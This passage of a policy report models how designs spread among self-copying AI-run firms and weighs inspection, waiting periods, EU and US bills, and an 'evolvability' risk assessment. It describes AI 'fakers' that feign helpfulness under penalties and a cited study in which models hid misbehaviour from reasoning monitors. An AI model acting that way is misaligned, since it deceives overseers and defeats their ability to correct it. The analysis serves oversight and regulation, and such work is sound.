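| 41 months (from the AI Act's publication to the first postponed duties) | 0.4% | 42% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With quarterly rounds, all three responses would come while the design was still rare, but with reliable daily rounds they would come too late. Weekly rounds would leave enough time for a response like Australia's, but probably not for new legislation.

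The starting share matters too. If one firm in ten already had the design, 13 reliable weekly rounds would raise the design's share to 28%. A design could easily start with that share among AI-run firms if many owners used the same template or copied the same instructions from a popular website.

### Acting before harm appears

A standing rule, such as requiring inspectors to approve every copy, works in each round of selection without anyone having to notice harm first. Even weak inspection can then be enough. If a harmful design gives firms a 10% advantage, inspectors can more than cancel it by preventing one in ten of those firms from copying.

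The same inspectors would achieve very little if they started late. After 18 months of reliable weekly rounds, 63% of firms would have the design, and the inspectors would need another 14 years to bring that share back down to one in 1,000. Inspectors who caught one in five would need about 13 months. Quickly reversing the spread of a design therefore requires much better inspection than preventing it.

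*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* similarly argues that if people begin to reward helpfulness only after their control over AI has ended, helpful AI lineages first have to regain the share they lost in the meantime. Selection can't bring back a lineage that has died out. Owners of firms could restore an honest design only if someone had kept its files.

Approving every copy would take a lot of work. If 1,000 firms each made one copy a week and each review took an hour, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 25 people. If the firms made copies daily, it would take 175 people.

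A minimum waiting period would be simpler, because nobody would have to judge the firm's behavior. For example, the law could forbid owners to copy a firm until it had traded for 90 days. A five-year transition would then allow about 20 rounds instead of 261 weekly ones, and a three-month response delay would allow about one. But the rule would also delay good designs, and owners might get around it by registering dozens of firms in advance and then installing whichever software had done best in them.

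A few standing rules already exist or are under discussion. Mills reports that since August 2, 2026, the EU has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act, another US bill, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

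The two US bills apply to models and the companies that develop them, but selection could continue among AI-run firms that use a model the government has already approved. If a developer released a new model every six months, 26 weekly rounds of selection would pass between approvals. Firms could change a great deal in that time through their instructions and records, even with the same model.

An emergency order could take effect faster, but it would stop every firm that relied on the model, honest or not. Officials might hesitate if thousands of businesses depended on it. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power is also meant for serious and immediate danger, so a gradual increase in misleading sales practices might not qualify.

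Another weakness of standing rules is that they also select, in every round, for firms that can get around them. In Lo and Zhao's example of a harsh penalty with imperfect inspection, fakers catch up with genuinely helpful AI instances after about 186 generations. With weekly rounds this would take 3.6 years, so a rule could seem to work for most of a five-year transition and then fail.

Penalties have had this effect in an experiment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues penalized AI models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping it.

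Fakers could also make a population look safer than it is. If the penalties ended, they would stop acting helpful at once, but selection would have made them common long before then. Regulators would need some evidence that firms can't easily anticipate, such as undercover purchases or interviews with former customers.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh propose a standing rule aimed directly at selection. In their letter of July 2026, they argue that most current rules examine what an AI system can do or what people use it for, and so can miss the point at which it becomes a population of lasting, modifiable agents. They would add an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for at least five properties:

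- The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It can produce new variants, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
- Rewards, test scores, profits or survival favor some variants over others.
- It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or an organization's procedures.

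Skyfall AI's Steve seems to have four of these properties. It rewrites its procedures, keeps the email approaches that work best, stores them in its instructions and deals with real customers. It doesn't appear to found or buy new businesses by itself, which is the first property. If Skyfall let it do so, its assessed risk would change a lot even though its model and skills stayed the same.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agent systems to keep lineage records, showing the earlier version that each set of instructions, memories and tools came from. If AI-run firms had such records, regulators could see a design spreading from one firm in 1,000 to one in 100, before it became common.

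Other parts of the proposal would speed up decisions and enforcement. Developers would agree in advance to fixed limits, such as a ban on agents that obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would sign each variant so they could revoke it later, and test beforehand whether they could shut the system down. If a regulator found a harmful design, it could then have every signed copy revoked in a day without tracking down each owner.

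None of these limits depends on speed. A firm that copied itself every ten years could have the same five properties as one that copied itself every day, even though the second could go through 3,650 times as many rounds in the same time. The assessment would be more useful if it also compared the system's generation time with the expected response delay.

The spread formula offers one way to set a minimum generation time. Suppose regulators want to act before a harmful design grows from one firm in 1,000 to one in 100. At a 10% growth advantage, this takes 24 rounds, so each generation must last at least 1/24 of the response delay. That is about four days for a three-month delay, 23 days for an 18-month delay and 51 days for a 41-month delay. The low estimate for a whole firm, 24 days, would only just meet the 23-day minimum.

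A design that doubled its relative numbers every round would need only 3.3 rounds. The shortest acceptable generation time would then be 27 days for a three-month delay and 164 days for an 18-month delay, the latter being longer than the middle estimate for a firm. These thresholds depend on the growth advantage, which nobody has measured among AI-run firms. Researchers could estimate it from lineage records, which would show how many copies each design leaves.
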